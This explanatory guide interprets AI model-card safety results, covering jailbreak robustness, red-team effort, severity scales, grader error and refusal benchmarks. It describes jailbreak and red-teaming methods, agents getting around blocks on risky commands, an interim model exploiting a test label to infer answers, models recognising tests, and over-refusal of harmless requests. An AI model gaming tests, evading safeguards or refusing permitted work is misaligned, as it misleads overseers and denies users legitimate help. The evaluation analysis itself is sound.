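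The published margins of error imply about 400 prompts in each row. Astra's 95% confidence interval on high-risk biology is 95.6% to 98.7%, so chance cannot explain the increase from GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.8%.

The choice of prompts can explain part of Astra's lead over older models. Prompts written to beat earlier models favour the newer one, as do test cases drawn from an older model's failures, and OpenAI says it expected the older models to score badly. The table is good evidence that Astra resists attacks that worked on its predecessors, but it does not show how much harder Astra is to break with new attacks.

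Comparing Astra with GPT-6 Sol is fairer, because the attackers targeted past models, which should not have included either of these. On high-risk biology, 14.2% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Sol and 2.7% against Astra.

A model trained on attacks from one program may also learn to recognise that program's style without becoming harder to attack in general. To check for this, OpenAI had a held-out attacker, whose prompts it had not used in training, write half the prompts in each category. The table combines the two halves, but it is still possible to calculate a minimum score for the held-out half. If all of Astra's failures on high-risk biology were in that half, it would have resisted about 94.6% of those attacks. In cybersecurity, the minimum is 83%. Astra's resistance therefore extends well beyond the attackers it trained against. But the held-out attacker also targeted earlier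 models, so it does not correct for the choice of prompts.

A model can also resist more attacks by refusing more requests overall. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of the GPT-6 models, did better than GPT-6 Sol on cybersecurity attacks, but OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. In the separate biology refusal test, Luna refused 42 of every 1,000 harmless requests, compared with 22 for Astra and 11 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's greater resistance may therefore have come with more refusals of biologists' harmless requests.

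Fixed test sets are most useful for checking that old weaknesses have not returned. OpenAI also replayed known jailbreaks against Astra with its safeguards on and found no material regressions. It then tried systematic variations of established attacks, which is a harder test because a filter that had only memorised the originals would miss them. None of the variations produced a working exploit on OpenAI's benchmark.

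A fixed set may cover only one technique. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government issued an export-control directive. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned at the start of July with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". That is a good repair of one known weakness, but the figure does not cover other techniques. It also leaves a failure rate of up to 1%, which may matter if an attacker can try a hundred times.

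### Scoring by attacker budget

An attacker usually needs only one success, so some tests measure whether the model can withstand a series of attempts. The number of attempts allowed is the attacker's budget. In OpenAI's version, a score of 80% at a budget of 50 means that the model gave no unsafe help at any point in 80% of the 50-attempt series.

If the model resists each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, its chance of surviving *n* of them is

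P(no success in *n* attempts) = pⁿ

Small failure rates add up over repeated attacks, as they do over a long conversation.

| Resists each attempt | Survives 10 | Survives 50 | Survives 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 0.03% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 67% |

A model that resists 98% of attacks has only about a 36% chance of resisting all of 50 attacks. To raise that chance to 95%, it would have to resist about 99.9% of attacks.

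Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. An attacker who learns from each refusal may have a better chance on the fiftieth try than on the first, so the model would survive less often than the formula predicts. The model would survive more often if its weaknesses were concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose the 2% failure rate arises because every attack works on two tasks in every hundred and no attack works on the rest. If an attacker picks a task at random and tries it 50 times, the model survives 98% of the time, rather than the 36% the formula predicts. In a live product, the developer may also close the account before the attacker has made all 50 attempts.

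Because of this, a measured curve is more reliable than a calculation from a single-attempt score. OpenAI plots the model's success rate against different numbers of attempts. If the curve levels off, extra attempts help the attacker little, probably because the remaining failures are limited to a few tasks. If it is still falling at the largest number tested, an attacker who made more attempts would do better, and the test has not shown how low the success rate can go.

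### Automated attackers that adapt

OpenAI built the attackers for its budget test from internal red-teaming exercises. These attackers can probe the model, respond to its answers and change strategy over several turns. Because they are not limited to prompts that worked on an older model, the test compares models more fairly than the fixed-set test does. Astra did better than earlier models, and OpenAI calls the result promising because it had kept these attackers out of training and they were quite different from the ones it had trained against. OpenAI ran both tests with the production safeguards off.

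Anthropic tests Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on. The attacker is a helpful-only model instructed to act like a human red-teamer. It can make up to 400 calls to Fable 5.1, is told when the safeguards block it, and can go back to an earlier point and try something else. Each task has a concrete goal inside an isolated test environment, such as locking a victim's files or stealing data, and an automated check determines whether the attacker achieved it.

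Checking the outcome this way avoids arguments over whether an answer was harmful enough to count, but it leaves out partial help. If the attacker obtained most of a ransomware program but could not make it run, the session would be scored as a full success for the safeguards.

Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Before the test, Anthropic removed two tasks, added seven and upgraded the grader that looks for cheating. It then reran the evaluation eight times each on Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Readers can therefore compare these four models' results with one another but not with those in earlier cards.

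A good result against an automated attacker is convincing only if the attacker is strong. In the prompt-injection tests on coding, the stronger version of Gray Swan's attacker succeeded about six times as often as the ordinary one. One way to judge an attacker's strength is to check whether it succeeds against other models on the same tasks. If it fails against every model, including ones with known weaknesses, the test may be too easy to pass.

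### How much effort the testers made

Human red-teamers can notice weaknesses that no automated test was designed to find, but they are expensive and can cover fewer tasks. A good result shows that a particular team did not get past the safeguards with the time and access it had. The table shows what the two developers disclosed about human and automated testing.

| Tester and target | Effort | Access or task | Result |
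|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker, Fable 5.1 | Up to 400 calls in a session | Feedback when blocked | About as robust as Fable 5 |
| Trajectory Labs, Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | Known software flaws in isolated environments | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs, Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | Cyber tasks | Nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon |
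| Gray Swan's automated attacker, Fable 5.1 | 200 queries and 24 code scenarios | Harmful and dual-use questions; files with known flaws | Useful information on 2 queries; no working exploits |
| OpenAI's automated search, Astra | About 200,000 GPU-hours for one part | The model's reasoning and internal safeguard policies | New jailbreaks, which OpenAI then addressed |
| Four outside firms, Astra | Not stated | Feedback on which safeguard blocked them | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

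Seventy-four hours is about nine working days for one person. A criminal group of five could put in the same hours in two days. That is enough time to find weaknesses a skilled person would notice quickly, but a small fraction of what a determined group could spend over several months.

The 200,000 GPU-hours are equivalent to running 1,000 Nvidia A100s, an older AI chip, for just over eight days. OpenAI counted only the computing used to run Astra in one part of the search, not the computing used to run the attackers, so the true total is higher. Computing time is an imperfect measure of effort, because a better attacker can find more with less of it. No formula converts GPU-hours into hours of human work or numbers of prompts, so readers cannot tell from the table which company tested harder.

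Gray Swan's test of 200 queries is the easiest to interpret because each query has a clear outcome. Half the queries were harmful and half were dual-use. The attacker succeeded on two, both dual-use. Having no successes on the 100 harmful queries is a good result, but the true success rate on similar queries could still be as high as about 3%. The attacker also got Fable 5.1 to identify flaws in the code scenarios, which Anthropic's policy permits.

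Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs used the same tasks as Anthropic's reports on Opus 5 and Fable 5. Repeating the tasks makes models easier to compare. But it also gives the developer time to strengthen its safeguards on those tasks, so after several releases they become more like a fixed test set.

### What it means when testers find nothing

OpenAI's own search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development, but its four outside firms found none that met the criteria. Both results can be true, and the difference shows how much a null result depends on access and definitions.

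OpenAI's internal testers could often read the model's reasoning and the private policies behind the safeguards, which helped them see why an attack had failed and how to improve it. The outside firms had less access, but more than an ordinary customer, because a special testing interface showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. Criminals would normally have neither advantage, but they would have no deadline and could share what they learned.

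OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks it found but does not say whether it did so before the outside firms began testing. If it did, they were testing a stronger system. Either way, OpenAI's internal findings are a good reason not to read the outside result as proof that Astra had no jailbreaks. OpenAI itself thinks any model of this kind probably has some universal jailbreaks, and its stated aim is to make them slow and expensive to find.

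The firms' null result also depends on what OpenAI counted as a success. A jailbreak first had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies prohibit. OpenAI then checked whether the jailbroken model was still competent, because some jailbreaks degrade a model too much for it to do useful work. In cybersecurity, it measured this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known software flaws. This sensibly separates serious jailbreaks from minor ones, but the firms may have found jailbreaks that did not meet the criteria, and OpenAI does not say how many.

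Anthropic gives more detail about its disputed cases. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that its policy allowed every request in them. One break involved finding and fixing a flaw. The other ten were the split-task sessions, four of which ended in an exploit with a weaker model's help. A reader could reasonably describe the same engagement as "no jailbreaks", "11 candidate breaks" or "four exploits with some help from Fable 5.1".

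Anthropic's reading rests partly on its expectation that less capable models would produce comparable results without Fable 5.1. That may well be right, but Anthropic reports no test of it. A simple test would be to give the weaker models the same four tasks without any material from Fable 5.1. The results would show whether Fable 5.1's "permitted" answers had contributed much to the exploits.

Developers and hackers also disagree in public about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Readers therefore need to know each developer's definition before comparing jailbreak counts.

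The time testers spend without finding a jailbreak is easier to interpret when we know how long similar systems took to break. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The institute also developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. By comparison, 74 hours without a universal jailbreak is a meaningful result for Fable 5.1. But the result also depends on the testers' skill, because a weaker team might have found nothing in GPT-5.5 after a month.

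Several null results can be useful without being conclusive. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the model has a universal jailbreak that a good team could find, and expects such a team to find it half the time if it exists. If one team finds nothing, the chance falls to about 67%. If a second, independent team also finds nothing, it falls to 50%. Two teams that use the same methods provide less evidence than two independent ones because they are likely to miss the same things.

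### Anthropic's scale for the severity of a jailbreak

A simple count of jailbreaks gives a trick that yields one mildly improper answer the same weight as one that unlocks everything. Anthropic therefore published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks when it brought back Fable 5. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's rating is based on its scores on four axes.

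| Axis | What it measures | Scores high when | Scores low when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | It gives expert-level help with severe consequences | Attackers could already do the same without it |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the same technique works on | It works across many targets or types of attack | It works on only one software flaw |
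| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the technique into a working attack | The model does most of the work | The attacker needs advanced skill with language models |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It is already public | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted tester keeps it secret |

A finding that scores zero for capability gain is CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the sum of its four scores sets a minimum level. Anthropic can raise that level, for example when it has no quick way to fix the weakness, but cannot lower it. The rule against lowering it is useful because Anthropic is rating its own product.

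Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe if it had worked before anyone else could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero. This is a reasonable way to measure added risk, but a rating can fall even when the safeguards have not improved.

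It also affects what the outside tests could have found. Trajectory Labs asked Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. One success on such a task might score low for capability gain, because attackers may already have what they need. A technique that worked on every task would be more worrying, since it might also work on unpublished flaws.

### Is "no critical jailbreak" a strong claim?

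Anthropic states that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. Its example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to discover and easy to weaponise, and affects a model that gives attackers a large gain in capability. The statement would still be true if Anthropic had found several jailbreaks at the next level down, CJS-3.

The discoverability axis further weakens the claim as a summary of testing before release. If a contracted red team found a universal jailbreak after months of specialist work and reported it privately, the jailbreak would score zero for discoverability, however much it would help an attacker. The rules allow Anthropic to raise the rating but do not require it to. If someone later published the technique, its discoverability score would rise to the maximum, even though neither the model nor the technique had changed.

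That scoring makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond to a report, but less sense for deciding whether a model is safe to release, because a well-funded group could spend months looking for a technique and would have no reason to publish it. Universal jailbreaks matter most to such a group, since one technique can work at many stages of an attack.

Anthropic makes the same claim about Fable 5, the model whose safeguards the Amazon researchers got past. Anthropic may be right that the technique was not critical on its scale. But the US government took the report seriously enough to issue an export-control directive, so "no critical jailbreak" does not necessarily mean "no jailbreak that matters". Anthropic has also said it found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Claude Opus 5.5. Because it says this about all these models, the claim is little help in choosing between them.

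The claim has some value, because Anthropic and its testers looked for a universal jailbreak that was already public and easy to use, and such a jailbreak would be an obvious reason to delay a release. But the scale covers only cybersecurity, so the claim gives no assurance about jailbreaks that unlock help with biological weapons.

Anthropic could make a much stronger claim by publishing the highest severity level its testers reached, the number of findings at each level, and how long the worst one took to find. OpenAI is working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks. If both companies adopted the same system, customers could at least check whether "none found" referred to the same kind of jailbreak.

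## Comparing scores between models and developers

If one model scores 96% on a refusal test and another scores 94%, the first may be safer, but the gap may also come from chance, grading errors, a change in the test, or differences in what the developers think a model should refuse. Readers can check for most of these before deciding which model is safer.

### Sampling error

A test covers only a sample of the requests that people could send, and another sample would give a slightly different score. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If a developer repeated the test many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a score *p* from *n* independent responses, the usual margin on each side is

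margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

A score of 95% from 300 responses has a margin of about 2.5 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many responses.

The formula breaks down at 0% and 100%, where it gives a margin of zero. If a model refuses none of 300 harmless prompts, its true over-refusal rate could still be above zero. To find a sensible upper limit, we can look for the rate at which a run of 300 prompts with no refusals would happen only 5% of the time:

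(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of prompts.

Anthropic gives no margin of error for Fable 5.1's 0% over-refusal rate on the API. If the margin on the model's harmful-request score is an ordinary 95% interval, that test used about 3,600 responses. If the harmless-request test used about as many, the true over-refusal rate could be as high as 0.08%, which is still very low.

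To compare two models, the reader needs the margin of error on the difference between their scores. For independent samples, this is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. The table applies this formula to three of Anthropic's API results.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Comparison model | Difference, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, all subjects | 94.67% (±0.73) | Opus 5: 96.34% (±0.16) | 1.67 (±0.75) |
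| Disordered eating, single requests | 95.69% (±0.96) | Opus 5: 96.89% (±0.56) | 1.20 (±1.11) |
| Self-harm, long conversations | 60% (±14) | Mythos 5: 54% (±14) | 6 (±20) |

The gap on harmful requests probably isn't due to chance. On self-harm, Fable 5.1 could be anywhere from 14 points worse than Mythos 5 to 26 points better. On disordered eating, the two models' intervals overlap, but the difference between their scores is still slightly larger than its margin of error. This shows why overlapping intervals, a common shortcut for comparing models, don't prove that two models are equally good.

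When a card reports many categories, some differences will also arise by chance. Across 20 categories, we should expect about one "significant" difference at the 5% level even between two identical models.

Repeated runs can make a test look larger than it is. Anthropic's Claude Code test, for example, has 610 malicious runs but only 61 different requests. If all the runs were independent, the margin of error on Mythos 5.1's 6.7-point lead over Opus 5 would be just under 4 points, and the lead would be clear. If each request always produced the same result, the test would effectively contain only 61 responses, the margin would be about 12 points, and the lead could be due to chance.

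### Grader error

When failures are rare, a grader with a small error rate can produce most of the failures in a card. The reported rate depends on three numbers:

observed failure rate = f × (1 − m) + (1 − f) × a

Here *f* is the true failure rate, *m* is the share of real failures that the grader misses, and *a* is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly marks as failures.

The next table uses invented numbers. A model gives 10,000 responses, and 0.5% of them are real failures. The grader misses 10% of those failures and wrongly marks 2% of the acceptable responses as failures.

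| | Grader fails it | Grader passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Acceptable responses | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

The developer would report a failure rate of about 2.4%, nearly five times the true rate of 0.5%, and more than 80% of the reported failures would be grader errors. If the next model halved the true rate to 0.25%, the reported rate would fall only to 2.2%, so a large improvement would look trivial. A bigger test would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number.

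A developer that knew the grader's error rates could work backwards to the true rate:

f = (observed rate − a) ÷ (1 − m − a)

But the answer is very sensitive to *a*. If the grader's false-alarm rate were 1.5% instead of 2%, the same observed rate would imply a true failure rate of about 1.1%, more than twice as high. Measuring false alarms that precisely would require people to check thousands of responses.

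In *BioTIER*, a test of how models handle biology questions, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) graded answers by majority vote among three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All three models agreed on about 96% of the answers they graded, and the researchers report similar agreement between people and models.

That is precise enough to rank the study's 52 models, whose scores on requests they should refuse ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. It would be far too imprecise to separate two models that score 99.1% and 99.5%. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since three models can make the same mistake. The jury's task was also fairly easy, because it decided only whether an answer contained the substance the user had asked for. A grader in a developer's own tests may have to judge whether an answer would help someone do harm.

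Using the same grader for both models makes their scores easier to compare, but the grader's errors cancel out only if they are equally frequent for each model. With a strict grader like Anthropic's, a model that tends to add harm-reduction advice will get more debatable failures than one that only refuses.

### Changed, saturated and retired tests

Anthropic notes below its tables that older models' results differ from those in previous cards because of "routine evaluation updates". OpenAI gives a similar warning, and its Astra card contains an example of how much a small update can matter. One of its tests measures how often a coding agent tries to get around a block on a risky command. On 3 September, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 5%. On 22 September, OpenAI reported rates of 7.3% for Sol and 4.3% for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna on a slightly updated version of the test. A reader who compared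 Sol's old score with Luna's new one would think the two models were almost equal.

This test is about agents overstepping their instructions, but refusal tests change in the same way, often for good reasons. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its long-conversation test on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new threats and tactics. The best comparison is therefore between models that the developer has run on the same version of the test, whose results usually appear in a single table.

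The products also change. Marshall and colleagues retested four models on 2 July 2026, within weeks of the first run, using the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Requests correctly refused, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 45% | 73.5% |

Grok was far ahead of Gemini in the first run, but Gemini was ahead by July. As Gemini's score rose, the share of its refusals that came at the API level went from none to almost all, which suggests that Google had added a filter around the model. Scores on harmless questions changed by no more than about two points for any of the four models. Readers should therefore check the date of a test as well as the model's name.

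Developers also change their tests because of saturation. Astra scored 99.99% on OpenAI's test of users' attempts to override a business's instructions, which leaves almost no room for a later model to do better. A saturated test can still show that a new model is worse than an earlier one.

The highest achievable score may be below 100%. In the grader illustration above, even a perfect model would score 98%, because the grader would wrongly fail 2% of its responses. OpenAI calls such a limit a "noise ceiling" and believes that scores on HealthBench, its test of medical answers, are approaching one.

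Developers usually replace saturated tests with harder ones. OpenAI has dropped two prompt-injection tests because they were saturated, and Anthropic has dropped CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known software flaws, for the same reason. Scores are likely to fall when a harder test comes in, even if the models are improving. OpenAI handled this well when it replaced two biology capability tests, reporting results from the old tests one last time in the same card as the new ones. It retired one of the old tests partly because some interim versions of the model had used a label in the test environment to work out how many answers were correct.

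### Google's relative scores

Because Google DeepMind publishes only changes, readers know just one thing about Gemini 3.7 Flash's failure rate on text safety, in percentage points:

new rate − old rate = 1.17

This is one equation with two unknowns, so any old rate from 0% to 98.83% would fit it. A reader can only work out a minimum for the new rate. Since the old rate cannot be negative, Google's grader must have failed Gemini 3.7 Flash on at least 1.17% of the test. In the same way, the model's rate of unjustified refusals must be at least 0.84%.

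Adding up the changes reported in several cards does not give a model's absolute score either. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a change of +0.10 points in text safety from Gemini 3.0 Pro. Even with a complete series of such changes, a reader would need an absolute score for at least one model in the series. The changes may also be on different scales, since Google warns in both cards that it has improved its evaluations and that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

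Without the absolute failure rate, readers also can't easily judge whether a change is due to chance. If the rate rose from 1% to 2.17%, a test would need about 900 prompts for the change to exceed its margin of error. If it rose from 20% to 21.17%, the test would need about 9,000. Google DeepMind gives neither the number of prompts nor a margin of error, though it says it expects some variation in the results.

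The false alarms that Google found in its manual review can explain an increase only if the new model triggers more of them than the older one did, because the same grader presumably raised false alarms about the older model too.

The baseline needs checking too. In the column heading, Google compares Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.6 Flash, but its footnote on the tone of refusals refers to Gemini 3 Flash. Tone is also the only measure in that table where a higher number is better.

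### Why Astra's biology scores disagree

Two careful testers can also give the same model different scores because they disagree about what it should refuse. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* divides 542 biology prompts into three sets. Under this scheme, models should refuse the 249 prompts about catastrophic risks no matter who asks. They should refuse the 149 dual-use prompts for the general public but answer them for verified researchers. They should always answer the other 144, which include harmless questions about risky subjects.

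Astra refused 82.9% of risky requests on this test and answered 95.3% of harmless ones. These results are compatible with OpenAI's own biology scores of 97% or higher because the tests differ in several ways.

| | OpenAI's internal test | BioTIER |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | OpenAI's own | SecureBio's, for general users |
| Prompts | Synthetic data, red-teaming and real traffic | Written by 15 experts with PhDs |
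| Partial answer to a risky request | Passes if the content is allowed | Fails if it contains any of the substance requested |
| Safeguards around the model | Off | On |

The configuration can't explain the lower outside score. Adding classifiers should make a system refuse more, so testing the model alone would probably have given an even lower refusal score on BioTIER.

OpenAI's policy and BioTIER's scoring are better explanations. Suppose someone asks for help with a virus experiment, and Astra answers the part that OpenAI permits and leaves out the rest. OpenAI would count that as a safe completion, but BioTIER would count it as a failure to refuse, even if the answer was incomplete and full of warnings. The test doesn't measure how useful or accurate the answer was, and SecureBio noted in its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that such answers vary in risk.

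The combined score also doesn't show which requests Astra answered, and OpenAI does not break it down by prompt type. A score of 82.9% means about 330 refusals out of 398. Astra could have refused all 249 catastrophic-risk prompts and 81 of the 149 dual-use ones, which would look mostly like a disagreement about policy. Or it could have refused every dual-use prompt and answered 68 of the catastrophic-risk ones, which would be much more worrying.

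Some failures may be common across the industry. Most of the 52 models in the study by Marshall and colleagues answered every prompt on one catastrophic-risk topic, which the researchers keep secret. That topic also accounted for 42% to 45% of the prompts that the four models best at refusing wrongly answered. Astra was not among the 52, but a high score on a developer's own test would offer little reassurance if the developer's policy had the same gap.

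A shared outside test is still the best basis for comparing developers, because it scores every model against the same policy. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another developer's model, uses the same 542 prompts and describes the result as refusal behaviour under a specified policy for general users. A trusted-access version of Astra for approved biologists should refuse fewer of the dual-use prompts, so a lower score for it would not be a fault.

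| Model | Risky requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99% |

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the best models refuse more than 90% of high-risk prompts. Astra falls short of that, but it refused about 7 of the 144 harmless prompts, compared with about 34 for Sonnet 4.6. Most of the Claude models' needless refusals were on questions close to the boundary. A developer worried mainly about weapons might prefer Sonnet 4.6's results, while a university would probably prefer Astra's. The Claude scores are older, so Anthropic may have changed its safeguards since.

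Astra scores 16.7 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on risky requests, with a margin of error of about 6 points if each prompt counts as one independent response. On harmless requests, Astra scores 3.7 points lower with a margin of 3.8, so that drop alone could be chance. OpenAI's internal test also found slightly more needless refusals, which makes a real increase more likely.

### Do models refuse differently when they recognise a test?

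A model that recognises a safety test might refuse more often than it would in real use, which would make its score better than it should be. Or it might help because it concludes that nobody will be harmed, which would make its score worse than it should be. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.7 Flash can correctly tell when it is in a test environment, but that work didn't measure any effect on refusals.

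The closest evidence on refusals comes from LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, which used research tasks with hidden biological hazards. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 13% of these tasks under a direct framing and between 14.5% and 19.6% under what LatchBio calls "meta evaluation". The benchmark has only 46 hazardous tasks, so the largest gap is about three tasks. LatchBio calls the estimates preliminary, partly because an API filter blocked many requests before the model could decide whether to refuse. The result suggests framing can affect refusals, but it does not isolate the effect of a model recognising that it is being tested.

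OpenAI simulated how its models would handle coding tasks from its own staff and searched their written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. It found such signs in 8.83% of Astra's runs, 4.76% of GPT-6 Sol's and 2.56% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic. The newer GPT-6 Sol had about 36% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 37% when OpenAI excluded every task on which any of the three models had voiced suspicion, so voiced suspicion did not explain the improvement in this case.

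Those flags were for agents overstepping their instructions, so the result may not carry over to harmful requests, but the rates give a sense of scale. If a model recognised 8.83% of the prompts in a refusal test as tests and never failed on those, a reported failure rate of 2% would correspond to about 2.2% on the rest. Recognising tests at that rate would matter little unless the model often recognised others without mentioning it in its reasoning, since a search of the reasoning would miss those cases.

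### Valid and invalid comparisons

| Comparison | Valid? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on harmful requests, in the API column of one card | Yes | Same test and configuration, and the gap is larger than its margin |
| Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on BioTIER's risky requests | Yes | Same outside policy and a large gap |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on BioTIER's risky requests | Yes, but there is no clear winner | A gap of 0.9 points could easily be chance |
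| Fable 5.1's 94.67% and the 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025 | No | The older test was in English only, and Anthropic has updated its tests since |
| Fable 5.1's harmless response rate and Astra's safe completion rate | No | Different prompts, policies and graders |
| Fable 5.1's 60% on self-harm and its 84% on child safety | No | Each subject has its own grading rules |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash's +1.17 points and another developer's failure rate | No | One is a change and the other is a level |
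| Grok 4.20's first BioTIER score and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score in July | No | Both products changed between the two runs |

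## Judging the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable

A developer can report every test result accurately and still be wrong to release the model, because the results must also support the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. That argument has five premises, about: what the model can do, who might misuse it, which steps towards harm the safeguards block, how hard the safeguards are to defeat, and how quickly the developer catches misuse.

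Cards rarely present the argument in this order, so it helps to write it out. The table does this for Astra and Fable 5.1.

| Step | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "Critical" in cybersecurity, "High" in biology and chemistry | May meet the lower of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons; lower of two cyber tiers |
| Who might misuse it | Novices seeking a known pathogen; large and small hacking operations | People with basic technical training; well-resourced teams |
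| What the safeguards block | Prohibited help and riskier dual-use help | Prohibited help and riskier dual-use help |
| How hard they are to defeat | An attacker should need "considerable time and effort" | "Extremely difficult, though not impossible", for cyber |
| How quickly misuse is caught | Account reviews, restrictions and bans, with no times given | Threat intelligence and rapid response, with no times given |
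| Conclusion | Safeguards are sufficient for public launch | Catastrophic risk from known weapons is low but not negligible |

The second row comes from the developers' threat models, which describe who might cause a harm and what steps they would have to take. The threat model affects every later premise, because safeguards that would stop a lone student may not stop a team with money and training.

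### How developers reach a conclusion

OpenAI writes an internal Safeguards Report for each major release and publishes a summary in the system card. For Astra, the company's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on the full report, and OpenAI's leadership made the decision. The cyber threat model covers three catastrophes: a self-spreading attack through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. For each one, OpenAI assesses whether Astra reduces the skill, time, money or effort an attacker needs. This is the right question, but the public summary does not give a separate answer for each catastrophe.

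A model meets Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It meets CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds. For cyber, Anthropic places a model in Tier 1 if it can meaningfully help with known attack techniques, and in Tier 2 if it can run whole operations by itself and develop new forms of attack.

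Anthropic's separate risk report contains the fuller argument about biology but not the one about cyber, because it covers only weapons, misaligned models and automated research. Mowshowitz's review *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) calls it odd to leave cyber out. Because of this omission, the card has to justify its cyber conclusion by itself. "Extremely difficult" is a strong phrase for the red-team results, which support something closer to "skilled testers did not manage it with Fable 5.1 alone in about 74 hours".

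Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts with an assessment of the risk a model would pose without safeguards. If the model reaches a "critical capability level", Google adds safeguards, assesses the residual risk and writes a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An internal governance body must accept the residual risk before release. The newer, lower "tracked" levels require a residual risk assessment but no safety case.

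Google's assessors can consider how well the safeguards work, how widely the model will be available, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what other companies already offer. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if a rival's model is equally capable and less protected. This reasoning is sound for one release, but three companies could each cite the other two and call their own contribution small while the total risk stays high. Google partly accepts this point, saying its safeguards will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. It also concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

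xAI has used a simpler rule. In its 2025 risk management framework, the company made it a condition of release that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. Outsiders can check a number like that more easily than a phrase such as "low risk". However, it leaves out who is asking and how often they can try. If 5% of requests succeed and nobody closes the account, an attacker who needs 20 answers can expect to get them in about 400 attempts.

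### Has the model crossed the threshold?

The argument a developer has to make depends on whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. If it hasn't, the developer can argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm in question, and weak safeguards matter less. Once it has, the developer has to show that the safeguards keep the risk down.

The second argument is harder to prove. OpenAI describes its capability tests as a lower bound, because better prompting, more time or further training could bring out skills that the tests missed. A low score therefore can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Astra scored below OpenAI's warning levels on all four of its current tests for the Critical level in biology. Readers would need to see that the scores were well below those levels before relying on that result.

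Refusals can also lower a model's score on a capability test. On one multiple-choice test about the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons, Astra scored 63.33%, well below the warning level of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals and partial answers as correct, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI used the higher figure, the cautious choice. A developer that used the lower figure could have reported that the model was below the warning level when it had only declined to answer.

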